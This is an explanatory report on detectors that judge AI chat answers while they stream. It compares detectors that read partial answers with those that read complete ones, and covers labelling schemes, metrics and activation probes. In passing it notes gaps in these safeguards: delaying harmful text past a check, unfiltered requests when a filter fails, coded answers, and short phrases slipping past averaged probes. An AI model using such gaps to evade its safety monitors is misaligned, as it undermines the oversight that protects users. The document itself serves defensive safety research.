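# Detecting unsafe AI output during generation: detectors that read a partial answer compared with detectors that read the complete answer

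## Why check an AI system's answer before it is complete?

Detecting unsafe output during generation means judging an AI system's answer while the system is still writing it, so that a harmful answer can be stopped before the user has read it. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, to refuse harmful requests. This training sometimes fails, so most providers add a separate classifier that inspects the conversation. Engineers call this classifier a guardrail or a moderator, and this report calls it a detector. A detector that reads an unfinished answer can stop it earlier than one that waits for the complete answer, but it has less evidence to judge from.

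### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. Given the user's prompt *x*, the model computes a probability for every possible first token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text as input. It picks token *t* from the distribution p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where y₍<t₎ is the prefix, the tokens already written. Because the software usually picks each token partly at random, two runs on the same prompt can diverge after any token.

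Chat services stream answers, showing the text as the model produces it, because users would otherwise have to wait for the complete answer. In *SentGuard*, which presents a detector that checks answers sentence by sentence, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed answers averaging 160 tokens at speeds from 20 to 320 tokens per second. At the lowest speed, an answer of average length takes eight seconds, and one of 2,000 tokens would take 100 seconds. By the time a streamed answer is complete, the user may have read all of it. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses* warns that streaming makes moderation harder because partial answers may be more difficult to evaluate.

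### Before, during and after

A check on the prompt is the earliest and uses the least compute, because the model has not yet run. It can establish what the user asked for but not how the model will reply, which varies between models. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers to help if the user has lost access to their own network. Another opens with "Sure!" and begins a list of steps. A classifier that reads only the question must give the same verdict in both cases.

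Mishra and colleagues tested how often the same prompt draws a harmful answer from some models but not others. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious" in their source datasets, but only 509 (8.5%) drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Exactly one model failed on 159 of these prompts, and all seven failed on only 18. The gap between the labels and the results is partly explained by two of the four source datasets, which use "malicious" to mean a prompt injection, a text that tries to override the model's instructions, rather than a request for something harmful. The models were also fairly small, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and another language model labelled most of the answers. Even so, a service that rejected every prompt labelled malicious would mostly have turned away users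 who were about to get a safe answer.

A prefix-only detector scores the prompt together with the part of the answer written so far. In the Wi-Fi example, the first few words are enough, but they are not always enough because an answer can change course. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer that begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then, after the word "However", gives a step-by-step guide for readers determined to do it anyway. A detector that read only the opening would have found little sign of harm in the answer itself. An attacker who knows about the monitoring can ask for such an opening, or try to delay the harmful part until after a check.

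A full-output detector scores the answer once it is complete, so it can use the whole text, including any late shift to unsafe content and any context that makes an alarming passage harmless. By then the provider has paid to generate every token, and blocking an unsafe answer protects people only if the user has not already seen it.

Checks on complete text came first because moderation began with human writing. A comment or a post arrives whole, and developers trained their classifiers on whole texts. Li and colleagues place Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard in this tradition, although Llama Guard was made for conversations with AI systems. In 2023, tools from ProtectAI and GuardrailsAI began running such classifiers on unfinished answers, treating each partial answer as if it were complete. In 2025, Li and colleagues compared the two practices, calling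 them "full detection" and "partial detection", and built the Streaming Content Monitor, a detector trained for unfinished answers.

### Four ways of delivering an answer

When to check the text and when to show it to the user are separate choices, and together they determine who bears the burden of keeping the output safe.

A service can hold the answer until a detector has checked all of it, so that users never see an answer the detector has caught. OpenAI's moderation interface supports this by returning scores along with the generated text, which the developer can review before showing anything. However, users with harmless questions, who are nearly all users, must also wait for the complete answer before they can read any of it. The detector adds little to that wait. A single check took 36 milliseconds in the replays by Yu and colleagues, compared with eight seconds to write the answer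 at the lowest speed. The discarded text can also cost the developer money. Microsoft's *Content filtering* warns developers on its Azure service of charges for answers that the filter then blocks.

The service can instead show the answer as it is generated, check it at the end, and withdraw it if the detector flags it. This avoids the wait, but the user may read or copy harmful text before it is withdrawn. That text could harm the user, or a third party if the user uses it against them.

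Checking text while showing it shortens that window. The service sends each piece of text to the user immediately while a detector checks it in the background, and if the detector flags a problem, the service withholds the rest. This gives users the fastest service, but they may see unsafe text before the detector flags it. Amazon's cloud service offers this as its asynchronous mode, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that pieces may contain inappropriate content until the scan completes. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or roughly 170 English words, and advises developers to redact what the user has already seen.

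In the last arrangement, the service holds a small piece of text in a buffer, checks it, releases it and goes on to the next. Both Amazon and Microsoft make this the default. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a newer guide, recommends it for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Holding text back makes it arrive slightly late and in lumps for all users, and some notice. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes Azure's streaming as "slow and in big chunks" and passes on a remedy that some users report, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter. Text then arrives faster, but users may see unsafe text before the filter catches it.

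With good engineering, holding text back for checking can add little delay. In the design of Yu and colleagues, the model writes the next sentence out of the user's sight while the detector checks the current one. An average answer in their replays needed 16 checks. Pausing for each check would have added 576 milliseconds, but with the overlap the checks added 36, at all speeds up to 160 tokens per second. The right buffer size depends on deadlines. A buffer of any size protects only against harm that the detector recognises before the text leaves the buffer, and only while the detector is running. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, a request goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or cannot finish in time.

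### Scores and alarms

A detector produces a score, typically an estimate of the probability that the text is unsafe. The provider adds an alarm rule to turn scores into a decision about whether to flag the answer. The simplest rule is a threshold, which raises the alarm when the score reaches some value η.

Commercial filters let customers change the rule for blocking text without changing the detector. Microsoft's filter sorts text into four severity levels, and the customer chooses whether to block text rated low or above, medium or above, or only high. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at its strictest setting blocks even text that the detector flags with low confidence, while a "detect" mode reports findings and blocks nothing.

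An alarm rule can also combine the scores of several tokens. Li and colleagues score every token and stop the answer only when *k* tokens have crossed the threshold. As they raised *k*, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 0.84 to about 0.98, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small *k* for a children's service and a larger one for customer support. Because these results all came from the same detector, an accuracy figure for a streaming detector means little unless the alarm rule is reported with it.

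With a plain threshold the logic fits in one line. Suppose the detector checks the answer after tokens γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ_K and gives the scores s₁, …, s_K. Then

alarm on the answer ⇔ max(s₁, …, s_K) ≥ η.

A full-output detector checks an answer once, at the final token, while a detector that checks every token makes as many checks as the answer has tokens.

The formula uses the maximum because a stop cannot be undone. For example, an answer might quote a fraudulent email to explain how to recognise one. Its score may be high at the quotation and low by the end of the explanation. A full-output detector judges the quotation and explanation together, but a prefix-only detector that fires at the quotation stops the answer before the model writes the explanation that would have cleared it. The provider can then ask the model for a new answer, but cannot recover the old one. A verdict of "safe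 so far", however, can change at any later check. An answer is therefore completed only if it passes every check, so adding checks at a fixed threshold can never reduce the number of unsafe answers caught or the number of safe answers stopped.

### Measuring a detector

The table below gives ten invented answers, five unsafe and five safe. Length is the number of tokens the answer would have if it were not stopped. Researchers usually know this number because they test on stored answers. Onset is the first token at which the answer contains unsafe content. The example service shows each token as soon as the detector has passed it, so the user never sees the token that triggers the alarm.

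| Answer | Length | Onset | Alarm at token | Detection delay | Exposure (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unsafe | 200 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| B, unsafe | 100 | 50 | 30 | −20 | 0 |
| C, unsafe | 400 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| D, unsafe | 200 | 120 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| E, unsafe | 300 | 251 | no alarm | – | 50 |
| F, safe | 150 | – | no alarm | – | 0 |
| G, safe | 80 | – | no alarm | – | 0 |
| H, safe | 250 | – | 50 | – | 0 |
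| I, safe | 120 | – | no alarm | – | 0 |
| J, safe | 300 | – | 240 | – | 0 |

Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of unsafe answers on which the detector raises an alarm. Here it is four of five, or 80%. Coverage can also be measured up to a given token. By token 50, the detector has raised alarms only on B and C, so coverage is 40%. Yu and colleagues report the same kind of measure, but count in sentences: the share of unsafe answers caught within the first *k* sentences.

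The false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers on which the detector raises an alarm at any point, here two of five, or 40%. Counting errors per check instead of per answer gives a much lower rate. If the detector checked every token, it made 640 checks on the safe answers before they ended or were stopped, and two of those checks were wrong. That is an error rate of 0.3%, but two users in five still lost a harmless answer. Yu and colleagues count per answer, so a safe answer that the detector flags at any prefix is a false positive.

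Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here four of six, or 67%. Unlike coverage and the false-alarm rate, it depends on how common unsafe answers are, so it is much higher in this table, where half the answers are unsafe, than it would be if unsafe answers were rare. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 3.66% of answers were harmful. At that rate, a detector with the same 80% coverage and 40% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 7%, so about thirteen of every fourteen answers it stopped would be safe.

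Alarm position is how far into the answer the alarm comes, as a token number or as a fraction of the length. Detection delay is the number of tokens from the onset of unsafe text to the alarm, and it is negative when the alarm comes first. Some papers use "delay" for position. In answers A and B, both alarms come 30% of the way through, but the detector fires 20 tokens after onset on A and 20 tokens before onset on B. Li and colleagues report that their monitor needs on average the first 18% of an answer, which is a position and does not show how much harmful text came before the alarm.

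Exposure is the amount of unsafe content the user sees before the stop. It depends on the delivery arrangement as much as on the detector. Exposure in the table totals 160 tokens. If the display ran 20 tokens behind the model, A and C would expose nothing, D would expose 60 tokens instead of 80, and the total would fall to 110. Answer E would still expose its 50 tokens because the detector never raises an alarm. If the service showed whole answers and withdrew them afterwards, A alone would expose 161 tokens. All these counts treat everything after onset as unsafe, which overstates the harm. In the harmful answers to harmful prompts that Li and colleagues collected, only 46% of the sentences were harmful.

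## How is a detector trained to judge an unfinished answer?

A detector learns from examples that each pair a text with a target, the score the detector should give that text. Most safety datasets have one label per answer, "safe" or "unsafe", which a person or a language model chose after reading the whole text. A prefix-only detector needs a target for every prefix. Answer A in the table above is unsafe, runs to 200 tokens and has its onset at token 40. Its label doesn't determine the target after token 5, when the text is still harmless, or after token 190, when the model may be writing a harmless closing remark. Developers have set these targets in five ways, and the detector's score means something different in each.

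### Running a full-output detector on the growing text

The easiest option is to train the detector on complete answers as usual and then run it on each partial answer, as the first streaming tools of 2023 did. This needs no new labels.

A detector trained only on complete texts can rely on the ending, such as a refusal or a warning. In use, most of the texts it scores break off mid-sentence. For example, "Thieves usually open this lock by" could begin a burglar's manual or advice for homeowners, and the detector has not been trained to score text whose meaning is still open.

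Li and colleagues measured the effect by training ordinary classifiers on complete answers and then running them on every prefix. Their largest classifier, built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5, passed 93% of harmless answers when it read them whole but only 63% when it read them prefix by prefix. The share of harmful answers it caught rose from 92% to 98%. The prefix results were this poor for harmless answers even under a lenient rule that required ten tokens above a threshold of 0.9 to raise an alarm. For ModernBERT, a much smaller classifier, the share of harmless answers passed fell only from 97% to 91%. The main fault in this test was that the detectors stopped too many harmless answers, although Li and colleagues had argued that such detectors would stop harmful ones late. Some of these false alarms would occur even if training matched use perfectly, because each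 extra check is another chance for one. The experiment does not separate the effect of repeated checks from the effect of training on complete answers.

The method can also waste computation. A classifier such as ModernBERT reads text in both directions, so each new token changes how it represents all the earlier ones, and it must reprocess the whole text. Checking a 160-token answer after every token therefore means processing 12,880 tokens. A detector built on a left-to-right language model can store its computations for the earlier tokens and process only the newest, for a total of 160. The trained prefix-only detectors described below all score text this way.

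### Labels for single words

Li and colleagues labelled each token in their dataset, FineHarm. They built it largely automatically, starting from about 43,600 answers that had each been labelled as a whole. The 29,564 benign answers came from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset. The 14,064 harmful answers came partly from WildGuard and partly from a Llama model without safety training. Three moderation services voted on the label of each newly generated answer.

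A language model then split every answer into sentences and labelled each one as harmful or benign. Li and colleagues kept an answer labelled harmful only if it contained at least one harmful sentence, and an answer labelled benign only if it contained none. In each harmful sentence, they marked the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful, and left function words such as "to" and "the" as benign. One of their examples answers a request to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into an email account, and suggest a healthy breakfast. They marked words as harmful only in the part about the email account.

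They had tried two other ways of finding the harmful words. One compared a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of it and marked the words to which the two models gave very different probabilities. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the answer became harmless, and marked the deleted words. They inspected the labels from both methods and did not trust them. Detectors trained on these labels also did worse, with F1 scores of 90 and 93, compared with 98 for the grammatical rule (F1 combines precision and coverage, with a maximum of 100). These scores measure verdicts on whole answers, so they do not show that the rule marks the right words.

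By the dataset's own counts, the consistency filter kept 91% of the harmful answers but only 55% of the benign ones. The labelling model was told to mark any sentence that was harmful "or sensitive", which helps explain the difference. A benign answer with one delicate sentence, such as a quotation from a fraudulent email, was therefore likely to be removed. This leaves FineHarm with few training examples of such answers, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms. The test answers came from the same filtered pool, so they include few such examples too.

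The Streaming Content Monitor is a Qwen2.5 model with two small scorers in place of its usual output layer. The token scorer runs at every token and estimates whether that token contributes to harm. The whole-answer scorer runs only at the last token, when the model has processed the full answer. The developers use it during training to adjust the model that both scorers share, so that the model's internal representation of an early token reflects whether such answers tend to turn out harmful, and they remove it afterward.

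Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which here has three parts:

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic.

L_tok is the penalty for wrong token scores, L_hol is the penalty for a wrong whole-answer score, and α and β set the weights. L_logic ties the scorers together through a rule: if the answer as a whole is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be harmful. With c_hol for the whole-answer score and c_tok for the highest token score, the probability that the rule holds is

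P(F) = 1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok, and L_logic = −log P(F).

Suppose the whole-answer scorer gives 0.9 but the highest token score is only 0.3. Then P(F) = 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the loss is 0.99. If training raises the highest token score to 0.8, P(F) rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. In the opposite disagreement, the whole-answer score is 0.1 and one token scores 0.95. P(F) is then 0.995 and the loss is almost zero, even though the token scorer is about to stop an answer that the whole-answer scorer rates as safe.

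Li and colleagues also wanted every token of a benign answer to score as benign, but the formula does not enforce this. For any given whole-answer score, it favours a higher token score, and only the token labels keep token scores low. Their experiments fit this reading. When they set α to zero, which left the token scorer without labels of its own, false alarms became frequent. When they removed the tie from the 7-billion-parameter monitor, coverage fell from 97% to 92%, while the share of harmless answers it passed rose from 98% to 99%.

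Within a harmful sentence, the training labels switch between harmful and benign from word to word, so a token's score measures that word's contribution rather than the state of the whole prefix. A single high score is therefore weak evidence, which explains why the monitor worked best when it raised an alarm only after four tokens scored above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

### A label for the point where the answer turns unsafe

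Qwen3Guard-Stream, from the team behind the Qwen language models, is trained to judge whether a partial answer has become unsafe yet. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team finds the first unsafe token in each answer, called the boundary, and labels every token before it as safe. The boundary token and all later tokens get the whole answer's label, which can be "unsafe" or "controversial" (content that some policies allow and others forbid).

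In the four-part answer from FineHarm, this scheme would label the breakfast recipe unsafe, because the text up to that point still contains the hacking instructions. That suits a detector whose alarm permanently stops the answer, but the detector is never trained to lower its score once harm has appeared.

To find the boundary, the team puts each prefix through two tests. In the first, several language models continue the prefix, and a full-output detector from the same family judges the completed answers. The prefix passes if the detector judges at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial. The team chose this threshold because it agreed well with human annotators in a pilot. On its own, this test would place the boundary too early. For example, a user might trick a model into explaining how to make a weapon, and the answer might open with "Sure". If 18 of 20 continuations were judged harmful,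 or 90%, "Sure" would pass the test even though the word itself is harmless.

The second test guards against this. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reads only the prefix and is told to judge the text as it stands, without guessing what follows. It would find nothing wrong with "Sure". The boundary is the first token at which both tests judge the prefix unsafe.

The detector is a Qwen3 model with two classifiers attached to its final layer. One scores the user's prompt once, when the prompt is complete. The other scores the answer at every token, and training averages the loss over all of these tokens. In answer A, with the boundary at token 40, that gives 39 safe targets and 161 unsafe ones. Most of the training signal from this answer therefore comes from text that is already harmful, and only a few tokens train the detector to recognise the point where the answer becomes unsafe. In use,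 the team counts an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row, so that isolated errors don't stop an answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that this detector scores about two F1 points below the version that reads the complete answer.

### The whole answer's label at every token

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a simpler method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained their output detector to predict from each prefix whether the complete answer would be harmful. Every prefix of a harmful answer, even its first word, has the target 1, and every prefix of a harmless answer has the target 0.

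These labels take little work to produce because they come with the data. The team wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted categories of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. The team enlarged the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

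Labelling the first word of a harmful answer as harmful introduces errors in individual cases, but they average out across many answers. Suppose 1,000 training answers begin with "Sure, here is" and 300 of them turn out harmful. This prefix then has target 1 in 300 cases and target 0 in 700, so the score that minimises the detector's loss is 0.3. The detector learns the probability that an answer with this opening turns out harmful, given the mix of answers in the training set. The averaging works less well for long prefixes, because each occurs only once and the detector has to generalise from similar ones.

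The loss adds up the errors at every prefix:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′)), summed over T′ = 1, …, T.

Here y is the label for the whole answer and p is the detector's prediction after T′ tokens. L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p when the answer is harmful and −log(1 − p) when it is not. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, which the team kept as a stabilising term with weight λ.

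The prediction p can be either the score at the current token or the highest score so far, which the paper calls the cumulative maximum. The cumulative maximum matches the way the service uses the detector, since a stop cannot be undone. Suppose the scores for a four-token answer are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. If the answer is safe, using the current score gives a loss of 1.52. Using the cumulative maximum changes the predictions to 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 and raises the loss to 3.72, because the false spike also counts at every later token. If the answer is harmful, the loss is 7.26 with the current score but only 3.37 with the cumulative maximum, because the correct high score at the second token carries over to the last two.

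Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved performance but could make training unstable. Only the highest-scoring token so far receives a correction, so the others learn nothing from that prediction. They therefore blended the two:

p = (1 − ω) · current score + ω · highest score so far.

The weight ω starts at 0, so that every token contributes to training from the beginning, and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through.

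This output detector reads the answer without the user's prompt, so it can miss answers written in a code that only the prompt explains. A separate detector on the prompt blocks requests that try to set up such a code. Sharma and colleagues designed the output detector to stop an answer at any token, and its loss covers every prefix. Li and colleagues list the Constitutional Classifiers among systems that typically need complete outputs and do not natively support streaming, which is wrong for the output detector.

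### Forecasting from many possible endings

A training set shows one ending for each prefix. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) generated more endings in *Predict, Don't React* to train StreamGuard, a detector that learns the expected harmfulness of the answers that could follow a given prefix. Their example is the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector trained on boundary labels may still classify this as safe because it contains no instructions yet, while StreamGuard should score it high if the likely continuations are harmful.

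To make a target, four language models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, each write four continuations of the prefix. Qwen3Guard's full-output detector scores the 16 completed answers, and their average becomes the target:

v̂ₜ = (1/16) · Σ O(x, y₍≤t₎ + continuation m), summed over m = 1, …, 16,

where O is the full-output detector's score between 0 and 1. If it finds 12 of the 16 harmful and gives each of them a 1, the target is 0.75. At the last token, where nothing remains to forecast, the target is the answer's own label. The team generated continuations only for unsafe prompts, since the harmful answers in its datasets all came from those.

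The Qwen team and Kavumba and colleagues start from much the same information. The Qwen team uses its second test to discard prefixes that lead towards harm but are not yet harmful, while Kavumba and colleagues train on that information. Their method is closer to that of Sharma and colleagues, although they criticise that method for passing the final label back to harmless openings such as "The". If the Kavumba and Sharma methods drew on the same distribution of answers, the ideal score would be the same, because a single ending is a rough sample of the possible endings. Sixteen samples give a steadier target but take more computation to generate.

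Kavumba and colleagues compared the timing of alarms on 813 unsafe answers from the Qwen team's test set. Annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence in each answer, and an alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. The false-alarm column uses a separate set of harmless answers worded like unsafe ones. The last two rows use the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of the average.

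| Detector (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Never | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The forecasting detector stopped about 22 more answers on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream, with nearly the same false alarms. This is weak evidence that forecasting itself helps, because in 91% of the test answers the first sentence was already unsafe, which left little opportunity to predict harm before it appeared. A detector that raised an alarm on the first token of every answer would score 100% for stopping answers on time. The two detectors also differ in their underlying model and training data.

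The choice of models to write the continuations made a larger difference than the choice of method. StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of answers when its targets came from Llama 3 8B alone, and for 85.9% when they came from Qwen2.5 7B alone. A dangerous opening looks safe if the model continuing it tends to refuse or change the subject. StreamGuard therefore forecasts what those four models would write, and a service whose model is more or less cautious would need different targets for an accurate forecast.

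Some of this work can be avoided. A detector trained with targets for only the first token and every eighth token after that was on time for 93.1% of answers, with 4.6% false alarms. Kavumba and colleagues also attached the targets to stretches of text instead of token positions, so they could train Gemma and Qwen detectors on targets made for Llama. A one-billion-parameter Gemma detector trained this way missed 3.5% of the unsafe answers.

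### Reasoning about the future after an alarm

A system can also wait for a first alarm before forecasting how the answer will continue. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and tends to stop harmless answers on sensitive subjects. For example, it may flag the word "overdose" in a text on preventing one. When this detector raises an alarm, the system runs a verifier, which is a copy of the same model with a small set of extra weights. The verifier summarizes how the answer will probably continue, then reasons about the prefix and the summary together. The service stops the answer only if the verifier also judges it unsafe.

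The team trained the verifier on answers cut at random points. For each cut answer, GPT-4o wrote a predicted continuation and reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the prediction with the real continuation, and the team discarded examples where the two disagreed or the reasoning led to the wrong verdict.

With GPT-4o as the protected model, the share of harmless requests refused fell from 28.4% under the original small detector to 7.2%, and the success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the protected model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 19.4% to 9.4%, and the jailbreak success rate fell from 8.6% to 6.4%. GPT-5 judged the outcomes in both cases.

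The two improvements have different causes. The verifier can only cancel alarms, so it cannot catch anything the first detector missed and cannot explain the drop in successful jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues had also trained the first detector further. When they removed the verifier but kept that training, jailbreak success with GPT-4o was 12.0% and refusals rose back to 28.7%.

They credit the better defence to a method that extracts the safety-related part of what the reasoning examples teach. It takes the gradient from the reasoning examples, which is the direction in which they would adjust the model's weights, and keeps only the part that lies along the gradient g from ordinary token labels. The combined update is

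g + λ₁ · c · g = (1 + λ₁ · c) · g,

where c measures how far the two gradients agree and λ₁ is a fixed weight. As the formula stands, the reasoning examples can change the size of a training step but not its direction, so much of the gain may come simply from more training on token labels, which a larger Qwen3Guard-Stream model supplied.

The verifier may write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before it gives its verdict, and the model keeps generating its answer in the meantime. By comparison, the average answer in the replays by Yu and colleagues had 160 tokens. Wang and colleagues report a total running time close to that of the original detector, but total time does not measure how much unsafe text gets through before the second verdict. A service would have to hold the text back until then or accept that users may see unsafe text.

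### What the labels cost and which errors they invite

The table applies the five methods to answer A, which has 200 tokens and turns unsafe at token 40. Targets run from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. For the boundary method, the table assumes 16 continuations per prefix, as in StreamGuard.

| What the developer labels | Target at token 5 | Target at token 190 | Work to label answer A | Error it invites |
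|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complete answer only | none | none | one label | Alarms on passages that later text would have cleared |
| Single words | 0 | 1 for content words in harmful sentences, otherwise 0 | one pass by a language model, then a grammatical rule | Alarms on sensitive words in harmless sentences |
| The boundary | 0 | 1 | 640 continuations to reach token 40, plus a judge's verdicts | Alarms too early or too late wherever the judge misplaced the boundary |
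| Every prefix, with the answer's label | 1 | 1 | one label | Alarms on openings and topics that harmful answers often share |
| Every prefix, with a forecast | the average over 16 endings | close to 1 | 3,200 continuations, or about 400 at every eighth token | Alarms on answers that would have ended safely |

The last error is inherent in the forecasting method. If a prefix has a true risk of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector stops every answer that begins with that prefix, including the 40% that would have been harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the other 60% would be. Stopping them all is clearly worthwhile to prevent instructions for making a nerve agent, but not to prevent mild insults.

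When a provider changes its rules, it has to update the detector's training data. For FineHarm, the language model would have to label the sentences again. Sharma and colleagues would edit the constitution and generate new examples, and they present this as a main advantage of their approach. For the boundary and forecasting methods, a developer who has saved the continuations can rescore them under the new rules instead of generating them again.

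Having people label individual tokens would avoid relying on a judge model, but people often disagree about the exact token at which an answer becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* cites this disagreement as the reason annotators marked whole sentences in its timing test. The team still removed answers on which the annotators differed.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that token labels are harmful as well as expensive, because they train a detector to react to isolated words. They had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 answers, chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to flag these answers before the marked tokens began. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the detectors reacting to keywords, which is plausible but not the only explanation. The annotators marked only explicit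 content, whereas FineHarm's instructions also counted sensitive sentences as harmful, so the monitor may have been doing what it was trained to do. This explanation fits Qwen3Guard-Stream less well, because its labels are meant to change only when the text itself has become unsafe.

Their own detector needs only whole-answer labels. It reads the internal activity of a full-output detector and stops the answer when features that were more active on unsafe training examples become strong enough. On the 300 answers, its alarms were distributed over the length of the text much like the human marks. This is weaker evidence than an answer-by-answer comparison, because the distributions could match even if alarms came early on some answers and late on others.

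## What do the generating model's own activations add?

Most detectors described so far are language models that process the text of the answer from the beginning, although the model that wrote it has already processed every word. A probe is a small classifier that reuses that processing. It turns the generating model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it reads and writes, into a score for the answer so far.

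### Reading numbers that already exist

For each token, a language model passes a list of several thousand numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. To continue a text sensibly, a model has to keep track of what the text is about, and the lists reflect this. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

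p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are learned, and σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The generating model writes exactly as it would without the probe.

Probes take very little arithmetic. In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, probing every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate detector with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Most of the slowdown comes from getting the activations out of a busy server. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a family of small probes. The first versions slowed the generating model by 2.4 to 5.3%, largely because the processor launched many tiny calculations and waited for scores to be copied. The team cut the slowdown to 2% or less by scoring only some tokens and copying the scores in the background.

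Each model needs its own probe because the five-hundredth number in the list means something different in another model. Retraining a model can also change what that number means. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes separate probes for 29 openly available models. Only whoever runs the model can read its activations, so a developer who rents a model over the internet usually receives only text and needs a detector that reads text.

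### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Sharma and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up led by Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei. The activations during the answer depend on the prompt, so the probe takes the prompt into account, unlike their earlier output detector. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, as in the earlier system.

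The probe computes a raw score for each token, z = w · a + b. During training, it averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens so one odd token does not count as an alarm. The table shows the effect on two invented five-token answers, with a window of three tokens and an alarm threshold of 0.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer, raw score | −3 | −2 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
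| Safe answer, average | – | – | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Unsafe answer, raw score | −3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Unsafe answer, average | – | – | −0.67 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

On raw scores, both answers trigger an alarm at token 3. With averaging, the safe answer triggers no alarm, and the unsafe one triggers it at token 4. A longer window delays the alarm further. If harmless tokens score −3 and harmful ones 4, a 16-token average first rises above 0 at the seventh harmful token, so a harmful phrase of six tokens goes undetected. In use, the team replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the server stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

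Under the earlier loss, a harmless opening that often leads to harm got a raised score. Sharma and colleagues wanted the probe to be free to score such an opening as harmless. They therefore weight each token's error by how high its averaged score z̄ is compared with the others in the same answer:

L = Σ vₜ · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

L_BCE is the same penalty as before, y is the label for the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The team set τ to 1. For the averages −0.67, 1.33 and 2.33 of the unsafe answer above, the weights are 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71. With equal weights, the low first score would account for 77% of the loss, and training would push hard to raise it. The new weights reduce its share to 23%. If the same scores came from a safe answer, the two high scores would be wrong, and the extra weight on them would raise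 the loss from 1.47 with equal weights to 2.13.

The weights add up to 1 within each answer, so a harmless answer with no high scores spreads them almost evenly, and its opening still gets weight. When harmful and harmless answers share an opening, the harmless ones therefore pull its score down, while the harmful ones pull it up only weakly. This brings the score closer to the boundary labels of Qwen3Guard-Stream without having to find each boundary, but the score no longer estimates the chance that the answer will turn out harmful.

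The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one about a third of that size. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, a weakness that does not show up when the threshold is set on general conversation.

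### Detectors with a memory

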